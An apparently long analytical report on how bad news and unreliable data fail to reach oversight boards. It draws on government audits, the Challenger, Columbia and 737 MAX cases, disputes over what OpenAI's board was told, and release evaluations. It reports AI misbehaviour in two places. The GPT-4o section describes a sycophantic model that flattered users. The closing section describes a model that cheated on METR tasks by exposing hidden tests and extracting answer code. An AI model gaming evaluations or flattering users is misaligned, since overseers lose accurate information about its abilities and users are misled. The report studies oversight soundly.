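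Data is often out of date simply because nobody has entered the new data. The Department of Homeland Security's reports to its own leaders and to Congress were not consistently accurate or up to date, partly because the officials responsible for entering the information did not all do so consistently, according to FEDweek's *DHS Oversight of Acquisitions Lacking, Says GAO*. A faster reporting schedule would not have helped, because the database was already out of date when staff began to write the reports.

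When Stewart finished his review of HS2 in January 2025, the official baseline still dated from 2020 and was no longer useful. The company and the department could not set a new one because they disagreed about the final cost, which the company estimated at £49–57 billion and the department at £45–54 billion. Stewart found that unrealistic targets lead people to ignore the performance measures, which removes the pressure to control costs. The Missile Defense Agency had the opposite problem, because it replaced its baselines too readily. A board avoids both problems if it sees the original baseline and a current forecast side by side.

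The missile agency eventually improved how quickly it could report flight-test spending. In 2016, it could not track the actual cost of each test because programmes divided up their costs differently and staff coded payments inconsistently. It introduced common cost categories and naming rules, and officials told GAO that they now had a daily record of spending on each test. GAO still found that the cost estimate for an October 2019 test had not been updated with actual spending nine months later. The agency then changed its guidance, and by June 2023 it could show GAO several estimates that included actual costs.

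### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Railways and missile interceptors have specifications and budgets, and their overseers make big decisions years apart. An AI developer cannot specify in advance everything a model will be able to do, and its review board may have to decide on another model within weeks. The comparison between these programmes and AI development is therefore weakest for missing delivery plans, such as the list Crossrail Ltd could have made of the work left in each station. An AI developer can still decide beforehand which test results would make it stop.

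Shifting baselines will probably also be a problem at AI developers, though they would look different there. Suppose five successive models complete 10%, 13%, 17%, 22% and 28% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If the review papers compare each model only with the one before it, they will never show a rise of more than six percentage points, although the success rate has nearly tripled. Anthropic's rule on when to publish a separate risk analysis also has a moving baseline, since each new Risk Report can raise the level that the next model must exceed to trigger one. The rule governs an extra publication, not approval of the model, which limits the harm.

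The Defense Department's objection to original baselines applies more strongly to AI. Once models can answer every question in an old test, a board learns nothing from comparing their scores on it. Developers have to replace tests often, so changed definitions are likely to cause more trouble at an AI company than they did in missile defence. Running the old and new tests on the same model before retiring the old test would at least connect the two sets of results.

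Omission is probably the kind of misreporting that applies most directly to AI developers. An evaluation that staff abandon or repeat is much like a cancelled flight test. The company has spent money and perhaps learned something, but a report on completed evaluations will not mention it. An internal-only model could also escape review, as the 42 Homeland Security programmes did, if reporting rules apply mainly to new releases.

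Unchecked figures are also a danger at AI companies, but they are easier to check there. A second team can rerun many evaluations in hours or days, whereas a construction project can't be repeated to test a contractor's estimate. Stewart also notes that HS2's main contractors earned more as the project spent more. A developer's own testers don't have that incentive, though they may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

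Some evidence from US defence programmes suggests that organisations that make decisions faster do not necessarily have fresher data. Programmes on a fast route called middle-tier acquisition aim to deliver new weapons or prototypes within two to five years. GAO's *Middle-Tier Defense Acquisitions* (2023) found that unclear rules on data and reporting limited what overseers could see of these programmes' structure, scope and technical details. Breaking Defense's *Unclear reporting guidance, inaccurate data hamper mid-tier acquisition oversight* (2023) reports that the responsible under secretary had also received inaccurate data. Two years earlier, GAO had found inconsistent cost reporting across middle-tier programmes worth about $31 billion. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency, which develops satellites quickly in successive batches, has similar gaps. In January 2026, GAO recommended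 that the agency require cost data from its contractors and update its estimates regularly.

Lighter rules, rather than speed itself, may have made the data worse in these cases, because the Defense Department created the fast route partly to spare programmes the usual procedures. Two years is also a long time in AI development. But a company that shortens its reviews to keep up with new models should expect similar problems unless it decides in advance which data the reviewers must still receive.

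AI boards may also never learn of a dangerous ability that testers missed, or an incident that nobody recorded, unless it causes visible harm. On a public programme, misreported costs and delays eventually come to light, when the project runs out of money or fails to open on time. Crossrail's sponsors were bound to learn the truth by December 2018, when the line was due to open.

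## Why bad news stops before it reaches the top

In three aerospace disasters, people inside the organisation knew of the danger, but those in charge heard nothing about it or only a reassuring version. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with its crew of seven. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators questioned the people involved and read their messages and test records, so it is possible to see where the information stopped, which audits of programme data rarely show.

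### Challenger: an objection that stopped at the third level

NASA approved shuttle launches through four levels of review. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme at Level II. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the warning through these levels.

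The warning was about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly and let hot gas through. That evening they held a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

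George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued hard against launching. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said this had to be a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch.

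Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard the original objection but not the private argument, so they did not know the engineers were still opposed. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. He later confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich. Around 11.30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

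| Person | Position | Knowledge of the objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson | Thiokol engineers, Level IV | The whole case, and that engineers still opposed the launch |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Marshall managers, Level III | The case, the first recommendation and its reversal |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | That some people at Thiokol had objected and the matter was settled |
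| Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager, Level II | None |
| Moore | Associate administrator, Level I | None |

The earlier history of the seals had not reached the top either. Since 1982, NASA had listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a primary seal failed on a 1985 flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. The review papers for that flight were several inches thick but contained nothing about O-ring problems. The commission concluded that the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch that day if they had known all the facts.

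### Columbia: requests for pictures and a reassuring slide

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2013) estimates that the piece was 21 to 27 inches long. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, so managers had two weeks to find out how bad the damage was.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The first came from photo analysts, who noticed the strike the day after launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, so their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager familiar with military imaging, to obtain better pictures. Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would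 inspect the wing, but he never received an answer.

Two more requests for pictures followed. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, called off the approach to the Defense Department after colleagues could not tell her who had a formal need for the images. Ham later told reporters that no formal request had reached her, and that she had accepted an analysis that found no danger to the flight (Spaceflight Now). Her account is consistent with the investigators', because the requests were made through informal channels. The engineers studying the strike should have been made a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place in the shuttle programme's procedures, but nobody gave them that status.

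Their analysis depended on a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat tiles. Engineers had calibrated it with pieces of up to three cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, but the team discounted the result, partly because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. A separate calculation for the wing's leading edge, based on tests with ice, showed penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and one possible impact was at 21 degrees. The team judged that foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice.

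Specialists could reasonably disagree about each of these judgements, but Ham's team needed to know that they were judgements. The investigators found that the engineers never fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty to her team. Boeing's summary slide made matters worse. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, directs readers to the page of the official report that criticises it. Managers read in the slide's heading that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to overstate damage. They could learn that the foam was far larger than anything in the tests only from the last lines, at the lowest level of the bullet points. A manager who read only the heading would have thought the model provided a safety margin and missed its main weakness.

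### The 737 MAX: a test result in six reports

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing assumed that if this happened by mistake, a pilot would respond in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". CBS News, reporting on the House Transportation Committee's investigation, says the result appeared in six internal reports over several years, but Boeing never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about it.

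Senior people inside Boeing also did not learn of the result. The aircraft's chief project engineer told the House investigators that he had approved a critical change to MCAS without knowing about the test pilot's warning. The finding was relevant to his decision and had been filed six times.

*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's announcement of the report, acknowledges that the committee's majority staff wrote it, so the report's harsher judgements may not have had bipartisan support. But Boeing has accepted that its assumptions about response times were wrong. The committee also conceded that Boeing had no obligation to share the test result, though it called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", as quoted by Business Jet Traveler. Boeing could therefore meet its reporting obligations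 and still withhold the most important test result.

After the first crash, an FAA office began reviewing MCAS, and its draft implied that the assumptions about pilots were faulty. Managers were still reading the draft when the second aircraft crashed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

### Fear of blame, and reports that get milder

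Most people dislike giving bad news even when it is not their fault. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). They had volunteers learn that another participant should call home about some news. Some volunteers were told the news was good, and others that it was bad. Volunteers passed on the good news more readily and more fully than the bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the "MUM effect", from "keeping mum". The volunteers had not caused the news and had no job to lose, so the reluctance is probably greater among staff who expect blame. But telling a stranger about trouble at home differs from telling a manager that a test has failed, so the result may not fully apply to workplaces.

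*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007), by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace, surveyed software project managers about how often they shaded their reports to senior management, in which direction and how strongly. The managers biased 60% of their reports and were twice as likely to make them too optimistic as too pessimistic, which implies that about 40% of all reports were too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. Using a mathematical model, the researchers estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate, because the manager's pessimism happened to cancel out an error in the underlying assessment. The managers were describing their own conduct, so the true rate of bias could be higher. Bias was about as common on low-risk projects as on high-risk ones, which makes it hard for senior managers to guess which reports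 to distrust.

The commission attributed Thiokol's reversal to the company's wish to accommodate a major customer, which is pressure on the firm more than on any one engineer. Fear of blame does not explain much of what happened there. Boisjoly and Thompson objected repeatedly in front of their bosses, and Hardy testified that anyone on the call could speak freely.

Softening is easier to document, because the commission collected several accounts of one message from the morning of the launch. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division of the contractor Rockwell, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. At the meeting, one of his vice-presidents, Robert Glaysher, said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him declining to give unqualified approval because of a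 small additional risk that nobody could quantify. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, did not think he had heard an objection. Petrone's judgment that flying was unsafe had reached Aldrich as a reservation, though nobody had lied. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, and it also determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

### When the objector has to prove the danger

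In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were fit to fly. Lund testified that on the night before the launch "the roles kind of switched", and that he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved.

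Even with better data, the engineers could not have proved that the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held on the day of the accident. An engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. The most anyone could honestly say was that the launch was outside everything they had tested, which was a good reason to wait.

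Columbia's engineers faced a similar difficulty. Managers would not ask for pictures without a formal need, but the engineers wanted the pictures to find out whether there was a need.

AI review boards will often have to make decisions based on inconclusive results. A tester who has had a new model for three days may be unable to show either that it is dangerous or that it is safe. If the rule is to release a model unless someone demonstrates harm, short testing makes approval more likely. A rule to release a model only if someone demonstrates that it is safe gives the company a reason to allow more time for tests.

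### Anomalies that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how bad news can stop without cowardice or deceit. According to the summary of her work in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". An unexpected fault appears, engineers study it and decide that they can tolerate it, and the next flight returns safely. Engineers then treat that flight as evidence that the fault is tolerable. After several rounds, staff no longer regard the fault as news, so they don't report it.

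NASA's handling of foam followed this course closely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank. NASA missed two of these losses at the time. Until October 2002, it classed each one it knew about as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that someone had to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. That month, after foam from another shuttle dented part of a booster, managers declined for the first time to use that label. They instead assigned an "action" to investigate the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

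At a flight readiness review that month, the manager of the tank project presented slides stating that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue and that the relevant design had not changed, although it had. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same place again. The investigators put the rate of loss at about 10% of flights, ten times what the safety office's figure implied. The office had left out three early losses and made no allowance for flights without usable pictures. The review papers for Columbia's own flight did not mention the previous foam loss, and the rules did not require this because the loss was classified only as an "action".

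Something similar happened with the O-rings. Aldrich searched the records after the accident and found that the booster project had not considered erosion an anomaly, so nobody had entered it in the system that would have brought it to his office after each flight.

The later chapters of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report draw the same parallel between the two accidents and blame NASA's organisational system for both. This is weaker support for Vaughan than it seems, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter. Her account also fits the years before Challenger better than the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers were saying loudly that the conditions were not normal. The commission saw a less innocent tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. Mulloy could have underrated the danger out of habit, while Reinartz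 could have kept quiet about it because he preferred to settle things at Marshall.

### The case for filtering, and the problem of hindsight

Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the O-rings were a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. His office dealt with many problems that never went to Aldrich or Moore, and he judged that this one broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. Aldrich testified that the programme did require managers to report critical problems to him and on to Moore, and he concluded that Marshall's managers had not thought this one significant enough. Mulloy still had a point about filtering, because part of a manager's job is to decide which problems to forward. Suppose a programme produces 200 warnings a year, of which two are serious, and its managers forward 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the rest. The top level will receive about 22 warnings, most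 of them false alarms. Without the filter it would receive all 200 and probably read them less carefully, but with the filter each serious warning has a one-in-ten chance of never reaching the top.

Failing to pass on a correct warning looks like negligence after an accident, because investigators know which warning was right and can trace it back through the files, past all the others that came to nothing. The evidence on the O-rings was mixed at the time. The worst leakage had occurred on the coldest flight, but hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Mulloy could cite two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. Photographing Columbia might not have helped either. Harold Gehman, who led the investigation, told senators it was unclear whether the best spy satellites could have detected the damage (CBS News). The 737 MAX result came from one pilot in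 a simulator.

The objection defends the people involved well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the filter. Staff had labelled the most important warnings before anyone was hurt. NASA had listed the booster joint as having no backup, and Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches. Contractors had classed the strike on Columbia as "out-of-family", or outside previous experience, within a day or so of launch. Boeing's test pilot used the word "catastrophic" six years before the first crash. A rule that sent such items to the top would not have required hindsight, only agreement beforehand on which labels it covered. It would also have sent up some false alarms, though far fewer than 200.

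### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from remedies that failed, and open invitations to speak up have the worst record. NASA asked everyone involved to call if the cold raised a problem, and Reinartz asked at the end of the conference call whether anyone disagreed. Ham said engineers who disagreed with the foam analysis were free, even encouraged, to speak up.

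Requiring each expert to state a position would have been more useful at Thiokol. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him before the company reversed its recommendation. A recorded vote would have shown Marshall that the engineers had not changed their minds, and Lucas said he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of them opposed it. Aldrich did poll Rockwell the next morning, but he got an ambiguous answer. Donald Kutyna, a general on the commission, complained that "maybe" isn't an answer in a launch conference. A board that requires experts to state a position should ask for a yes or no and record the answer in its papers.

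The value of a direct channel depends on who receives the message. Lucas, who ran Marshall, learned of Thiokol's concern at about seven on the evening before the launch. At five the next morning, his managers told him it had been resolved. He said the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the launch officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. A direct line to Aldrich might have changed the outcome. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company had changed its position, and NASA's managers told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. He even overheard part of their call to Aldrich.

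An independent safety office does not guarantee a different decision either. At the October 2002 review, NASA's head of safety challenged the claim that foam was not a safety issue. The participants agreed to call it an "accepted risk" instead, and the next two shuttles flew with no change to the tank. Safety staff were largely silent during Columbia's flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this had undermined oversight.

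NASA made large changes after Columbia, including a more structured Mission Management Team and independent engineering staff. According to BTW Media, an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. Another large piece of foam came off during that flight, but this is weak evidence about the new reporting channels, since better reporting doesn't by itself keep foam attached. Observations on the recovery effort published by SpaceRef are more worrying. They describe how NASA could relax a standard that proved hard to meet and still appear to have reached its goal.

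Protection from retaliation, which the law provides in some cases, would help an engineer who is afraid to write down a bad result. But it would have done little for Boisjoly, who had already spoken up, or for staff who had stopped seeing foam as a problem.

Automatic reporting does not depend on anyone being brave or alarmed. The commission found that NASA had no system that forced all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. If every waiver had gone to Moore, he would have heard about the O-rings six times before Challenger's last launch. But a rule that reports events automatically relies on how they are labeled, so a manager can avoid it by calling an anomaly an "action". A review board that adopts such a rule should also require notice whenever staff downgrade a category of event or stop recording it.

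## What AI company boards were told, 2022 to 2025

The evidence about what AI companies tell their boards is much thinner than the evidence about NASA or Boeing, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Some of these directors have since described what Altman did not tell them, in interviews and under oath in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI.

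The trial, in April and May 2026, produced sworn testimony but no finding on whether that testimony was true. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawyers used the testimony of former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was not asked to decide whether OpenAI's directors had good information.

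### Toner's claims about the board

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She claims the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told a podcast, as quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). In the same interview, she said Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, leaving directors unable to tell how well those processes worked.

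Toner was not under oath on the podcast. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she testified by video at the trial about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work. Two former directors have therefore supported the general charge under oath, but their testimony does not prove each example.

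The ChatGPT example is also less damning than it sounds. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and managers may honestly have thought it too minor for the board. If so, they misjudged its importance, but managers often find it hard to guess what directors would want to know. Toner said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when directors raised concerns. Some of those explanations may have been true, but directors who depended on Altman for information had no good way to tell which.

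Altman himself seems to have lacked important information. Former employees revealed in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements put their vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this and should have. The agreements also gave former employees a strong reason not to tell anyone, including directors, what they had seen.

### The joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Three disputed episodes involve its approvals.

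In the first, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the safety board had reviewed the model. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified to this at the trial, and the test was one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Campbell did not think the model posed a major risk but, according to CryptoRank, she thought the company should establish safety processes it could rely on people to follow.

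Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that nobody at OpenAI had told the directors about the missing approval. One director heard about it from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Campbell's testimony supports the claim that the test skipped the review. The separate claim that managers kept this from the directors comes from Hagey's reporting, not from a formal finding.

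In the second episode, according to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. If this is right, Altman gave the directors false information about a safety process, as Toner alleged on the podcast. Hagey's account doesn't establish whether he lied or was mistaken.

The third episode has the most direct testimony. Mira Murati said in a video deposition that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A New Yorker investigation cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*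 identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management. Altman allegedly made the statement to an executive, not to the directors, but it could still have kept the safety board from receiving any papers on the model.

Even a genuine approval may have been weak evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety and described the safety board's methods as "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom. A director who knew that the safety board had approved a model would still have needed to know what its members had checked.

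### A memo that relied heavily on one person

Before the directors dismissed Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that this had been his view, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He did not send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

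One section of the memo dealt with GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board. All its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. At the time, he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realised he had only heard about it secondhand. The memo suggested people the directors could interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up and had not discussed it with the other directors.

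The directors therefore had a problem similar to the one they were complaining about, because they were relying on a long memo by Sutskever, who wanted a particular decision and had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had checked few of its claims with the people involved. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. This does not show that the accusations were false. When Sutskever testified, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by standing behind the memo. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

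Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo also can't count as two independent sources on GPT-4 Turbo, since his information came from her. Collections of old allegations call for the same caution, because repeating one person's account in several articles doesn't corroborate it. Two watchdog groups published a long dossier, *The OpenAI Files*, in 2025, but *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) notes that the press had already reported much of its content.

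### What Altman, OpenAI and WilmerHale answered

In court, Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). These answers concern his character and don't settle what happened in each episode. OpenAI called the suit a competitor's attempt to slow it down.

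OpenAI's main answer to the former directors is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the firm to investigate his removal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, which agrees with Sutskever's description of a rushed process. Taylor cited these findings in reply to Toner's podcast interview in May 2024.

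The review is the only formal investigation that bears on these claims, so it deserves considerable weight. But it mainly addressed why the directors acted and whether they had to. They quite possibly dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, in part because of inaccurate statements about safety reviews. The summary does not establish whether Altman misdescribed the GPT-4 approvals, and without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined them or what it found.

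### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, is an easier case to assess because OpenAI admits it made the wrong decision. It released an update on 24 and 25 April that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

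OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the information that the people who approved the update had. The programmer Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison (2025)).

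During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

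The test results on the finished update generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those to the old one. Users seemed to like it. But an A/B test measures things like thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a model that flatters them, so the trial was weak evidence that the model didn't flatter users.

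Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

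OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. An example with invented numbers suggests why this was a mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault. If a test does not measure the fault, a good result leaves the chance of one at 10%. Now suppose testers feel uneasy about six of the 10 faulty updates and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 24 updates that make them uneasy, six are faulty, or 25%. A reviewer can therefore learn more from vague unease than from an excellent score on a test of something else. The unease would not have justified abandoning the update, but it was a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what had bothered the testers.

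OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish the known limitations of even small updates. These changes are sensible, but the account is OpenAI's own, and it omits how many testers had doubts and who made the final decision.

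### Which failures better data would have fixed

The cases involve three different failures, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Case | Alleged or admitted failure | Main evidence | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Information withheld | Toner's interview | Automatic notice of every launch |
| GPT-4 test in India | Review skipped, then information withheld | Campbell's testimony on the review; press report on the directors | Regular comparison of deployments with approvals |
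| GPT-4 features | Information misstated | Press report | Direct access to the safety board's decisions |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Information misstated | Murati's testimony | Written advice from the legal department |
| GPT-4o update | Warning given too little weight | OpenAI's admission | A test for flattery, and a rule for handling testers' doubts |

The misstated approvals are the problem that better data would most clearly have fixed. Whether a safety board approved a feature is easy to check, and Toner reportedly discovered the discrepancy just by asking for the documents. If the safety board had sent every decision directly to the directors, it would not have mattered whether Altman's account was dishonest or careless. More frequent reports from Altman would have helped much less, because Toner says the directors had stopped believing him.

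Withheld information is harder to deal with, since a director can't request documents about a test she has never heard of. OpenAI could have sent its directors lists of all deployments and approvals, which would have shown that the India test had no approval. But Microsoft ran that test, so OpenAI's records might have omitted it unless Microsoft was obliged to report it. Even if the directors had been told everything, they might still have let ChatGPT go ahead, and Campbell herself saw little danger in the India test.

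The GPT-4o decision was only partly a data problem. OpenAI already knew about the risk of flattery and could have measured it, and a flattery score would probably have stopped the update. But colleagues whose job was to notice what the tests missed had also warned the decision-makers in time, and they released the update anyway. The new evaluation should catch the same fault if it returns. For a fault that nobody has thought to measure, testers' unease may again be the only warning, and more data will not help unless reviewers are willing to delay a launch because testers are uneasy.

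## Why evaluation results can mislead a release decision

A board can receive complete and accurate test scores and still misjudge the model, as the people who approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update did. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or tested a different version from the one released. The questions may be faulty or too easy. Results can also be misleading if the model cheats or detects that it is being tested.

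### One model, three estimates

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. Its main measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 take people an estimated eight hours or more.

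METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

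| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Likely conclusion from the figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A familiar kind of model; existing safeguards will do |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | A large advance; delay the release and test further |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Possibly able to automate AI research; consider stopping |

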